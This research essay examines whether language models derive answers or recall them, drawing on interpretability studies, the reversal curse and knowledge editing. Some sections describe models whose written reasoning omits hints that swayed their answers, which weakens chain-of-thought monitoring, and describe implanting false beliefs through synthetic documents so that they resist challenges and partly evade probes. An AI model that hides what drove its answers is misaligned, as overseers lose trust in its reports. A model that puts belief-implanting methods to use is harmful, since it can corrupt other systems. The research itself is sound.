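Models may still be inferring, rather than drawing on a very large stock of associations, even if they can chain facts only when the bridge entity linking them appeared often in combined contexts during training. People also combine familiar facts more easily than obscure ones. A chess player who sees a three-move combination in a common opening but misses the same idea in a strange position still worked out the one in the opening.

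A better test is how much training the model needs to answer combined questions, such as who created a certain person's favourite programming language. If it has to be trained on every combined question, its answers are memories. But if it needs such training only on the intermediate items, in this case the languages, it can answer questions that nobody has asked. Suppose a model has seen 50 programming languages in combined contexts, and a researcher then teaches it the favourite languages of 1,000 invented people, one fact per person. If it can name the creator of each person's favourite language, it has given 1,000 answers that it could not have stored, whereas a lookup table would have needed 1,000 new entries.

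Such a model would be inferring, at least by the standard that the same mechanism must combine premises with other contents. If it failed with a 51st language that it had met only in isolated facts, this would show that the mechanism has a narrow range, not that the 1,000 correct answers were remembered. The 20% accuracy that Balesni and colleagues found with real second facts is a weak version of this result, because each of their sets had only about 20 invented facts and the model failed more often than it succeeded.

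The models that Karmim and colleagues trained, by contrast, needed exposure to combined statements about the very people in the questions, and they remained at chance on three-hop questions even for those people. Someone who had learned a general way of getting from a person to that person's friend should be able to use it twice. The models were small and may have had too few layers for a third hop, but their results can be explained without inference. The models could have learned to treat "Zinedine's closest friend" as another name for Thierry, much as "the 17th US president" is another name for Andrew Johnson.

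Wang and colleagues treat retrieval and reasoning as the ends of a continuum, on which a task is closer to reasoning the more a model has to transform what it retrieves. Two-hop questions are fairly near the retrieval end, since each step is a single lookup. Answering one is still an inference, though an easy one, if the model uses both facts.

How much credit a model deserves for answering the Tesla question correctly therefore depends on what else it can do. If it also answers correctly for other people and other ages, it probably has some general way of getting from an age to an element. A sharper test would be to teach it that an invented person died at 86 and then ask the same question about that person. A model that had only learned to link Tesla with radon would be unlikely to answer "radon" again.

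## Evidence about the steps between question and answer

If a model derives "radon" from Tesla's age at death, its internal activity should represent the number 86 before the answer appears, and changing that representation should change the answer. Researchers have looked for both signs, mostly with simpler questions, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?"

### Reading an intermediate step

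Let *h* be the list of numbers that a model holds at one position in the text. After the last layer, the model rescales the list and multiplies it by a fixed table, *W*, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. A method called the logit lens does the same with the list from an earlier layer ℓ:

scores = *W* · norm(*h*_ℓ)

The highest-scoring tokens are roughly what the model would produce if the remaining layers did nothing. If "86" ranks near the top in a middle layer but appears nowhere in the text, the model probably represents that number at that layer.

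A probe can find information that the logit lens misses, because it learns from examples which patterns of activity go with which values. But it may also learn the answers themselves from those examples. After enough of them, it could link the pattern for "Tesla" to 86 even if the model never retrieves his age, so experimenters have to test the probe on people who were not in its training examples.

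Even a perfect reading shows only that information is present. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) found that information can be present without being used. They trained a three-layer model on chained arithmetic with the numbers from 0 to 49. Given 6, 9 and 4, for example, the model has to compute 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, subtract 50 to get 5, and then compute 5 × 4 + 1 = 21. Between question and answer, it passes through six extra positions that hold internal activity but no text. Using the logit lens, they found the intermediate value (here 5) at all six.

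Liang and Pan then gave the model a problem with one number changed, and replaced its activity at a single position with activity from the original problem. This restored the original answer about 80% of the time at the first of the six positions and about 70% at the second. It never did so at the later positions, although the value was just as readable there. But the third or the fourth position alone was enough for most problems when the researchers prevented the answer from drawing on any other. In an ordinary run, the model presumably relies on the earlier copies of the value, so changing a later one makes no difference.

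An intervention can show that a representation matters, but a failed intervention doesn't rule out that the model uses the information, because the model may hold another copy. Replacing one value with another is the most informative intervention because we can predict the particular new answer it should produce, whereas deleting a value may just damage the model.

### Early studies of two-hop questions

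Before building the two-hop test without shortcuts, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked inside three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, using prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". If the model identifies the singer as Stevie Wonder, the logit lens should give the first token of his name a higher score for this prompt than for one about "Thriller". The score was higher for 71% of prompts in the smallest model and 78% in the largest, compared with 50% expected by chance.

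To test the second hop, they slightly changed the model's internal activity in the direction that raised the score for Stevie Wonder, then checked whether its predictions moved closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened for 61% to 65% of prompts, depending on the model, and larger models did no better. Both hops succeeded for about 40% of prompts, compared with 25% expected by chance.

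Yang and colleagues call the evidence substantial for the first hop and moderate for the second. It is weaker than the percentages make it look, because a score that moved at random would still rise half the time. Suppose the model identifies the singer in a fraction *f* of cases and the score otherwise goes up or down at random. For the first hop, *f* + (1 − *f*)/2 = 0.71, so *f* is only 0.42. For the second hop, 64% in the smallest model corresponds to 0.28. The combined figure adds little, since the smallest model's highest combined score was 0.46, and one would expect about 0.45 (0.71 × 0.64) if success on one hop were independent of success on the other.

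The results also varied widely across the 52 types of question. For up to 12 of them, both hops succeeded far more often than chance, as with questions asking for the national anthem of the country led by a certain president. But a small push in the right direction shows only that the model *can* use the bridge entity, and its actual answer may have come from somewhere else, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

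In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) investigated where in the network each hop takes place. They used Patchscopes, which copies the model's activity while it processes the question into a different prompt. That prompt contains a few descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", followed by a placeholder. The copied activity goes in the placeholder's position, and the model then describes whatever that activity represents. The researchers removed questions that a model could answer without part of the wording, such as when it completed "The spouse of *Imagine* is" with "Yoko Ono".

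In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, John Lennon first became readable at the word "Imagine" around layer 8 on average, and Yoko Ono at the end of the prompt around layer 17. This order is expected if the model first identified the bridge entity, Lennon, and then used it to find Ono. When Llama 3 8B failed to combine two facts it knew, the bridge entity was readable just as often as when it succeeded (46% of cases), but about three layers later. Biran and colleagues suggest that the model finished the first hop too late, when the remaining layers no longer held the fact needed for the second.

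To test this, they took activity from a later layer and fed it back into an earlier one, so the model could use the early layers again. Across six models, this could correct 32% to 66% of the failures. A failure counted as corrected if any combination of layers worked, and a model with 40 layers has 780 combinations, so some successes may be luck. Lateness also can't explain why Balesni and colleagues' model failed to chain invented facts that it stored in the right order.

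### Swapping Texas for California

Anthropic's Dallas example gives much better evidence of use. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Single units in a network tend to respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a more readable replacement for part of the network. The replacement has 30 million components called features, many of which respond to one recognisable concept. The researchers could then draw a graph of how the features affect one another for a given prompt.

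In the graph for this prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital. Together these activate features that favour saying "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut, so the model seems to reach Austin by two routes at once.

A graph of the replacement is only a hypothesis about Claude, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude completed the sentence with something that was not a capital. They then replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt and found the features for California. In the original Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento".

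A remembered link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer. The swap also shows that the step from state to capital works for at least one other state. But the California features came from a prompt that also asked for a capital, so they may already have carried some information about Sacramento. In that case, the experimenters had partly supplied the answer.

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem with puzzles that never state the task. Given "Toronto, Ottawa. Sydney, Canberra. Shanghai," a model has to work out that the next word is the capital of the country the city is in. The researchers copied activity into such a puzzle from one about universities and telephone codes. If the university was Swiss, the answer to the source prompt was a number, and "Bern" appeared nowhere in that prompt.

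Researchers copied the activity of only two attention heads in Google's Gemma 2 27B. The capital of the university's country then rose from a typical rank in the hundreds or thousands among possible next tokens to the top 10 at least 73% of the time, and to first place more than 40% of the time. The heads must have passed on something like the country, which the rest of the model then turned into a capital. A much smaller Gemma model had only a weak and noisy version of this mechanism.

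Anthropic has since found similar flexibility in a newer Claude model. The method, the Jacobian lens, corrects a fault in the logit lens, which assumes that every layer represents things in the same way. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines the correction as a matrix *J*_ℓ, the average effect of a small change at layer ℓ on the final layer's activity at that position and later ones:

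*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*_ℓ

scores = *W* · norm(*J*_ℓ *h*_ℓ)

The average covers a thousand varied texts, so the scores reflect what a pattern generally makes the model more likely to say at some point. To swap two concepts, the researchers exchange the amounts of the two corresponding patterns in the activity and leave the rest unchanged.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes such a swap for the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the model's representation of "France" with that of "China" on four prompts, and the model answered with China's capital, language, continent and currency. The model evidently used one representation of the country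 to answer all four questions.

When the researchers deleted the most active of these patterns throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently and retrieved facts from passages about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero. General damage is therefore an unlikely explanation, but it can't be ruled out because Claude's poems and summaries also got much worse.

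The same work shows that a swap may change only some of Claude's behavior. When a swap replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage, Claude named the language as French and chose Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but continued the passage in good Spanish. Claude must have also represented the language in some other way. The lens also covers only concepts that a single token can express, and *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited, warns that the patterns the lens finds are at best an approximation of the space in which the model thinks.

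All of these swaps come from cases the researchers could analyse. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their results show that Claude can chain facts internally, but not how often it does.

### Whether the hops happen in order

The studies so far suggest that a model finds the bridge entity and then the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) dispute this for longer chains in *Layer-Order Inversion*. They applied Patchscopes to questions with two to four hops that GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity still came before the answer. But on four-hop questions, Llama's final answer became readable at the end of the prompt around layer 4 on average. The first bridge entity became readable slightly later, between layers 5 and 6, at the name the question starts from.

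Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers recall many things that the words of the question make likely, including possible answers, and that later layers select among them. They compare the early recall to intuition. To test whether this recall mattered, they corrupted the activity at different positions. In GPT-J, corrupting the early layers reduced the probability of the correct answer more at the end of the prompt than at the starting name. In the stronger Llama model, the starting name mattered much more.

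I doubt that this refutes step-by-step reasoning. Suppose a question asks for the capital of the country where a novel's author was born. "London" is a likely answer before anyone has identified the author, and a person might think of it at once and still work through the steps to check. An answer that is readable early may be such a guess. Liu and colleagues kept questions for which the models got both the final answer and every single fact right, but this does not remove answers that a model could guess. Their evidence counts against a strict version of the theory, in which no trace of the answer can appear until every earlier hop is complete. It also shows that one can't infer the order in which a model uses pieces of information from the order in which they become readable.

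A model may also skip steps because the answer hardly depends on them. On chains of four or more steps, Liang and Pan could reliably read only the last one or two intermediate values. In their arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division by 50, earlier values often hardly matter. For example, multiplying by 25 gives 0 if the previous value was even and 25 if it was odd. When they changed the arithmetic so that multiplying by anything except zero lost no information, accuracy fell and the intermediate values became harder to read or disappeared.

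### Steps spread over filler tokens

Filler tokens let researchers watch a computation spread over several positions. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put rows of dots between question and answer for two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One question asks for the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon (74 + 6 = 80). In DeepSeek V3, the logit lens tended to show the first number at the early dots and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer.

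When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually still readable but the sum was missing. This failure is much like that of the polonium model, which has both facts but can't combine them. An accuracy score probably couldn't have distinguished it from a failure to retrieve one of the facts.

Brauer and colleagues recovered the intermediate values 82% to 94% of the time across four kinds of task, without specifying in advance what to look for. A language model picked the values from a list of the 50 strongest candidates, so it might have guessed some of them. But when the researchers removed the true values from the list, guessing did not make up for their absence.

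They also tested whether the model uses the activity at the dots when it answers. They took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, such as two people's ages at death, and moved the activity at the dots from the first question to the second. The first question's answer then rose from about 96th place to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers. With 100 dots, the model gave that answer only 13% of the time. This low figure is not very surprising, because the model could still read the second question. The dots clearly carry information that affects the answer, but the model seldom relies on them alone.

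### Written steps and rationalization

Reading a model's written reasoning may not be enough to learn how it reached its answer. The model may reach the answer internally and then write steps to rationalize it, as people do when they defend a decision they have already made. Anthropic researchers observed something close to this when they gave Claude a hard problem with a hint about the answer. Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to it. By contrast, when Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, its internal activity represented the square root of 64, as its written steps implied.

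A model's account of its own method is even less reliable. Claude adds 36 and 59 by two parallel routes, one that estimates the size of the sum and one that finds its last digit. When asked how it got 95, it instead describes carrying the 1, as schools teach. It gives this explanation after the answer, so the explanation cannot have produced the answer.

Researchers have used hints to look for rationalization on a larger scale. They ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint pointing to one option. If the hint changes the model's choice but the written reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. Turpin and colleagues found such omissions in 2023. According to Brauer and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that newer models trained to reason in writing mentioned the hints they had used at rates often below 20%,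 though much higher in some settings. Arcuschin and colleagues found rationalization on comparison questions without planted hints.

Emmons and colleagues replied in 2025 that the models in such experiments didn't need written steps to reach their answers. If a model does need them, the steps can't be a rationalization of an answer it already had. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues accept this in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), but show that necessary reasoning can still be seriously incomplete. They count written reasoning as necessary if the model has less than a 1% chance of giving the answer in question when it must answer immediately.

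One of their tasks was to diagnose thyroid disease. To estimate how often a detail such as the patient's sex affected the answer, they compared how often the model was right with the detail (*p*₁) and without it (*p*₀). At least a fraction

*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

of the correct answers must then have depended on it, assuming that the detail does not make the other routes to the right answer more successful. If a model is right 50% of the time with the detail and 30% without it, *R* is 40%. Among correct answers that needed written reasoning, the patient's sex mattered in at least 19% and a clinical detail in at least 24%, but the reasoning almost never said so.

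Bürger and colleagues offer the natural explanation that a model may need to write in order to convert laboratory values into familiar units, and may then take account of the patient's age in a single pass. The written steps would then help produce the answer without including every premise. This omission is a serious failure for someone monitoring a model for bias, but it matters less to the question of whether the model derived its answer, because the model may have derived it from more premises than it listed.

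Even if the model needs the written steps to reach its answer, they might help only by giving it more tokens to compute with, as filler dots do. To rule this out, an experimenter has to alter a step. Suppose a model has written "Tesla died at 86" and the experimenter changes the number to 79 before the model continues. If it answers "gold" (element 79), its answer depends on the line. If it still answers "radon" (element 86), the answer may not depend on the line, or the model may have corrected the error. Because the model may have stored Tesla's age at death, invented facts or arithmetic would work better.

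Brauer and colleagues compared dots with written reasoning on systems of equations, and their results suggest that written steps can do more than report a solution the model has already found. With dots, the intermediate values appeared in much the same order as in a single pass, spread across the available positions. With written reasoning, each value became readable through the logit lens just before the model wrote it. If the model had solved the whole system in advance, the later values should have become readable sooner, unless it represented them in a form the logit lens can't decode.

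### Whether reasoning is really internal

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that researchers should by default study reasoning as a sequence of internal states. Wang compares this view with two rival hypotheses, that the written text mainly carries the reasoning and that most of the benefit comes from extra computation, whatever its form. The success of written reasoning doesn't show which of the three is right, because writing changes the text, the internal states and the amount of computation at once.

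Wang argues for internal states partly from the omissions in written reasoning and partly from two findings. Before a model finishes writing its reasoning, its internal activity can be used to predict whether its answer will be correct, and changing a few internal features can improve reasoning without any written steps. Extra computation alone would not explain why those particular features matter.

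The best evidence that written text carries a model's reasoning comes from systems that force the answer to depend on that text. In some of these, the model writes a formal problem that a separate program solves. Wang accepts that text can carry the reasoning in such systems. Wang also accepts that internal states should no longer be the default explanation if changes to the text repeatedly had stronger effects than comparable changes to internal states, with the amount of computation held equal. Few experiments have made that comparison.

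I find the choice between text and internal states somewhat artificial. Text can affect a model only by changing its internal activity, so intervening on that activity will have an effect even when the text is indispensable. Someone who multiplies long numbers on paper does each step in their head, but would fail without the paper. Similarly, if a derivation has more dependent steps than the model has layers, a model without recurrent depth must pass some intermediate results through the text, though the words it uses may not mean what they appear to mean. For a short chain such as the Tesla question, the text may be unnecessary, and Wang's default seems right.

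### A test for "radon"

Suppose a model immediately answers "radon" to the Tesla question. Finding 86 in a middle layer would be evidence that it had retrieved his age, and replacing 86 with 79 would test whether the answer depends on that number, since the answer should then change to "gold". The experimenter should take the pattern for 79 from a text unrelated to chemistry, such as one about another person's age, to make sure it does not already encode "gold".

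This swap doesn't test the other premise, that element 86 is radon. To test that, the experimenter would have to change the model's weights. Replacing the age is much easier when a model writes out its reasoning, because the experimenter can edit the text, even if outsiders can't inspect the model's internal activity.

An answer that stayed "radon" after the swap would be the hardest result to interpret. The experimenter may have missed a second copy of the number. Or the model may have both chained the facts correctly and remembered the pairing, much as Claude seems to have reached "Austin" by two routes. If the remembered pairing was enough to produce the answer, the model would have carried out the derivation, but its answer would not have depended on it.

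## Whether newly learned facts bring their consequences with them

Teaching a model a new fact is a clean test of whether it draws consequences, because the consequences were not in the text it learned from. For example, researchers could teach a model that Tesla died at 79 and then ask which element's atomic number equals his age at death. If the model answers "gold", a remembered pairing can't explain the answer, because no text is likely to connect Tesla with gold.

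The test works only if the fact is new to the model and the answers are hard to guess. *MedKIT* (2026) checked this for medical evidence from after 2025. On questions with three possible answers, five models averaged 35% to 41% before they had learned the evidence, close to the 33% expected from guessing. But on open questions that required combining findings, they already scored 67% because of the way the answers were graded, so a score of 70% after training would have looked like success despite being almost no improvement.

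### Facts learned in one direction

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model that learns a fact in one order can also give it in reverse, which is about the simplest consequence a fact can have. For example, if Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*, then the director of *A Journey Through Time* is Daphne Barrington. Both names are invented. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on 30 facts that put the name first and 30 that put the description first, each in 30 wordings. They added 30 more facts in both orders so that the model could learn that such sentences can be reversed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

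| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50% is partly due to scoring, since a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. The zeros are harder to dismiss, because Berglund and colleagues found that the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. They concede that nobody can test directly whether a model has deduced something, but this finding is evidence against the possibility that the model drew the conclusion and didn't state it. Neither larger versions of GPT-3 nor a bigger set of facts improved the results.

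When the prompt contained the sentence, GPT-3 reversed it almost every time, and even its smallest version scored at least 97%. The models could therefore make the inference, but not from what they had learned in fine-tuning.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, 79% of the time. When they asked it for a child of each parent it had named, it gave the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. This is weaker evidence, because outsiders don't know the order in which GPT-4's training text stated these facts, and OpenAI may have trained it not to reveal information about individuals. The Llama-1 models, which had no such training, showed the same kind of gap.

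"A is B" doesn't always entail "B is A". Socrates is a philosopher, but not every philosopher is Socrates. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore states the test in terms of relations. The model is trained on *A R B* and is then asked about *B R*⁻¹ *A*, where *R*⁻¹ is the inverse of *R*. For example, the inverse of "A is the mother of B" is "B is a child of A".

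Two statements related like this are true in exactly the same possible worlds, so on Stalnaker's theory they are one belief, which GPT-3 either had or lacked. Elga and Rayo's theory fits better, because GPT-3 had the information for answering one question but not the other, like the crossword solver in their example.

### Why the reverse is missing

Berglund and colleagues suggest an explanation. Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" adjusts the weights to make the title more probable after the name. This may add information about the title to the model's representation of Barrington. But the training doesn't reward adding information about Barrington to the representation of the title, because the model never has to predict her name from the title.

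*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that training a model only on forward facts does not teach it to answer the reverse questions. The relevant weights form a table, with one block used for forward questions and another for reverse questions. This training fills the first block and leaves the second at zero, so the right answer to a reverse question scores no higher than the wrong ones.

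A different kind of training does help, as this explanation predicts. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on one reversal task, while Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the order reversed but names left intact. This greatly improved the models' answers to reversed questions.

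A model trained this way may answer reversed questions without inferring the reverse. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to restore words hidden in sentences. On the invented celebrities, this raised accuracy on reversed questions to 45% for Google's Gemma 3 4B and 86% for BERT. But accuracy fell to 0% when the researchers never hid the answer to the reversed question during training. The models could produce Barrington's name from her work only if training had required them to predict it.

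The models' representation of a fact was far from their representation of its reverse. A linear probe also detected no difference between the step from a fact to its reverse and the step from that fact to some other fact. A more complicated link may exist, but the simplest interpretation is that the models store the fact and its reverse separately. If so, they recall the reverse rather than deriving it, and the remedy works by teaching them the consequence as another fact.

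*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared the two ways of supplying facts more systematically, by either fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or putting the same documents in its prompt. On Berglund and colleagues' questions about celebrities, with four names to choose from, the model scored nearly 100% with the documents in its prompt and close to 0% after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model did worse than the 25% expected from guessing because, whatever the question, it chose a name it had been trained to give as an answer. Its low score can therefore reflect this habit as well as a missing fact.

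Their other result makes the curse look less absolute. They built a system of 110 categories of animals and objects, modelled on real ones but described in nonsense words. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, at a rate above chance, probably because related facts provided another route to the answer. Someone who has read "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" can guess that eagles are birds without reversing anything. Much real knowledge has this kind of support, unlike a fact about an invented film director.

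### Edited facts

Knowledge editing aims to change a single fact in a language model by calculating a small adjustment to selected weights. The best-known method is ROME, which Meng and colleagues used to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A successful edit should also change whatever depends on the fact, but it is not always clear what does. Suppose an edit makes Tesla's age at death 79. The answer to the combined question should then become gold, which has atomic number 79. But the edit doesn't determine whether his date of birth or his date of death should change. He could have been born in 1856, as he really was, and died in 1935 or 1936, or he could have been born seven years later and died in 1943, as he really did.

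Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call such further changes ripple effects. In one of their examples, an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. They test six things:

- Carminowe's sibling should now be Prince.
- The professions of Prince's siblings should include Carminowe's.
- The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who was Prince, should include Carminowe.
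- The edit should also hold for "Prince Roger Nelson".
- Tyka Nelson should still be Prince's sibling.
- Prince's mother should stay the same.

The evaluation covered only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Three editing methods still averaged 38% to 66% accuracy, depending on the model and the set of facts. The edits nearly always carried over to other names for the same person, but GPT-2's accuracy was between 14% and 39% on consequences that required a logical rule or a second fact.

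The edits evidently did damage beyond the fact they were meant to change, so GPT-2's errors may not be due only to a failure to draw the consequences. On questions whose answers should have stayed the same, such as the one about Prince's mother, its accuracy fell to between 34% and 39%, although it had answered all of them correctly before. Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 errors from each of three models after ROME edits, and only 20% to 27% were the old answer. The rest were different wrong answers, unrelated text or responses such as "unknown".

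Some of the expected consequences also do not strictly follow from the edit. One of the benchmark's rules is that siblings have the same mother, which is false of some half-siblings. Another example works only if a footballer who changes teams also changes his country of residence. A careful reasoner might therefore accept the edit and still answer "unknown".

The best results came from leaving the weights unchanged and starting the prompt with a sentence such as "Imagine that Nicholas Carminowe would have been the sibling of Prince". For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this beat the weight-editing method ROME by 29 percentage points. But this method tests only what the model does with a supposition.

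*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested longer chains. If an edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as British prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. Most of the edits are less realistic. One example makes James Watt the creator of the film robot WALL-E and moves Watt's employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The employer of WALL-E's creator should then be headquartered in Beijing instead of Emeryville, California, where Pixar is.

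The table shows their results for GPT-J as percentages. The researchers chose chains in which the model could recall each fact. They counted a chained question as correct if the model answered any of its three wordings correctly.

| Editing method | Edited facts recalled | Chains with every fact recalled | Chained questions, immediate answer | Chained questions, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
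| none | – | 100 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

After MEMIT edits, the model could state every fact in 91% of the chains but answered only 7% of the questions that required combining those facts. The edits are probably tied to certain wordings, so the model's own intermediate steps don't retrieve the edited facts. A failure to combine premises doesn't fully explain the low score, because written reasoning should then have restored it to about its level before the edits, and it recovered only a small part of the loss.

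*MQuAKE* also describes a system that keeps the edits in a searchable list outside the model. The model splits the question into parts, answers each part, and checks the answer against the closest entry in the list. GPT-J answered 39% of the questions correctly with this system when one chain was edited at a time. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests which step fails inside an edited model by separately scoring the edited fact in a new wording, the unedited fact, and the two-hop question. It also separates edits to the first hop from edits to the second.

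### Facts implanted with documents

GPT-2 and GPT-J are small and old. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, and asked how far it came to believe them. One of the facts is that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They compared three methods:

1. A persuasive prompt asserts the fact. Claude wrote 20 versions, and the researchers used the most effective one.
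2. AlphaEdit, a more recent relative of ROME, changes selected weights.
3. A language model writes articles, textbook passages and other documents from a world in which the fact is true, and the researchers fine-tune Llama on 40,000 of them, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts.

To test whether the belief generalized, they gave the model tasks that depended on the fact without mentioning it. For the cake example, the model had to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Both the prompt and the documents usually led the model to act on the implanted fact, while AlphaEdit mostly didn't.

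The researchers then tested whether the model would keep the belief when challenged. They told the model that someone had just trained it on something false, had it look for errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. Beliefs from documents mostly survived, but beliefs from prompts often collapsed. Making Qwen3-32B reason for longer before answering also hardly changed its answers when the facts had been implanted with documents.

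The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance (it weakens with the square). A model trained on documents about this false law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. This resembles the conflicting belief states that Stalnaker and Lewis described in people.

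Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements. It usually classified the implanted claim as true and the correct one as false, whether the claim had been implanted by prompting or by training on documents. They then trained a stricter probe to separate implanted falsehoods from truths, and tested it on facts it had not been trained on. It still identified most implanted falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones implanted through documents, such as invented events dated after the model's original training. Its success doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the falsehoods it identified, since the probe may have responded to some peculiarity of the artificial documents.

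By these tests, training on documents can produce something close to an ordinary belief if the fact is plausible, but AlphaEdit does not. Putting the fact in the prompt produces something more like a supposition, which the model uses as long as nobody challenges it.

The result is weaker evidence about derivation, because the documents came from a detailed description of the imaginary world that included some of the fact's implications. A few of the 40,000 documents about hot ovens may well have discussed bakery safety. Slocum and colleagues found that the variety of the documents was a main reason the beliefs generalized so well, better than after training on paraphrases. Variety might help the model connect the fact with other information it has learned, or it might just mean that the text stated more of the consequences. To distinguish these explanations, one would have to remove every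 document that states a given consequence and see whether the model still draws it.

### Conclusions drawn during training

In some experiments, models do reach conclusions that no training document states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances from known cities to unknown places, which had names such as "City 50337". One exact distance puts the unknown place on a circle, a second usually leaves two possible points, and a third determines which is correct. The researchers added noise to the distances and used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no single example revealed a place's location.

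City 50337 was a code name for Paris. After about 5,000 training examples for each of five places, the model could often say which country City 50337 is in, or what people eat there, without writing out any steps, though its training had included no questions of either kind about the place. In similar experiments, models trained on single coin flips could report that a coin was biased, and models trained on pairs of numbers could state the function that links them. The models did better than chance but were not reliable, and they failed to learn some of the functions.

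Here, unlike in the earlier comparison with the prompt, GPT-3.5 did better after fine-tuning than with up to 200 of the examples in its prompt and no written reasoning. *Connecting the Dots* infers that the model had probably learned during training that City 50337 is Paris, rather than recalling many distances at once and working out the answer when asked.

A model can do this but fail to reverse a sentence, plausibly because training rewards only the first. Representing City 50337 as Paris helps it predict all 5,000 distances, whereas knowing who directed *A Journey Through Time* does not help it complete a sentence that starts with the director's name. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that models learn from a text what serves their training task and often miss what could serve a different one. It contrasts this with an old finding that rats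 ignored the food and water in a maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty, but ran straight to the food when they were hungry later.

Thousands of small weight changes during training produced the conclusion that City 50337 is Paris. When the model then outputs that City 50337 is in France, it may combine "City 50337 is Paris" with "Paris is in France", but it no longer needs the distances it was trained on. We can therefore credit the model with believing that City 50337 is Paris even if it never derived this in any forward pass.

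According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), a later example comes from Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on examples of insecure code, after which it said "The code I write is insecure". *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) classifies this and the City 50337 result as induction, because the model finds a pattern in many observations. The paper itself studies abduction, in which a model uses facts from earlier training to explain examples it sees later.

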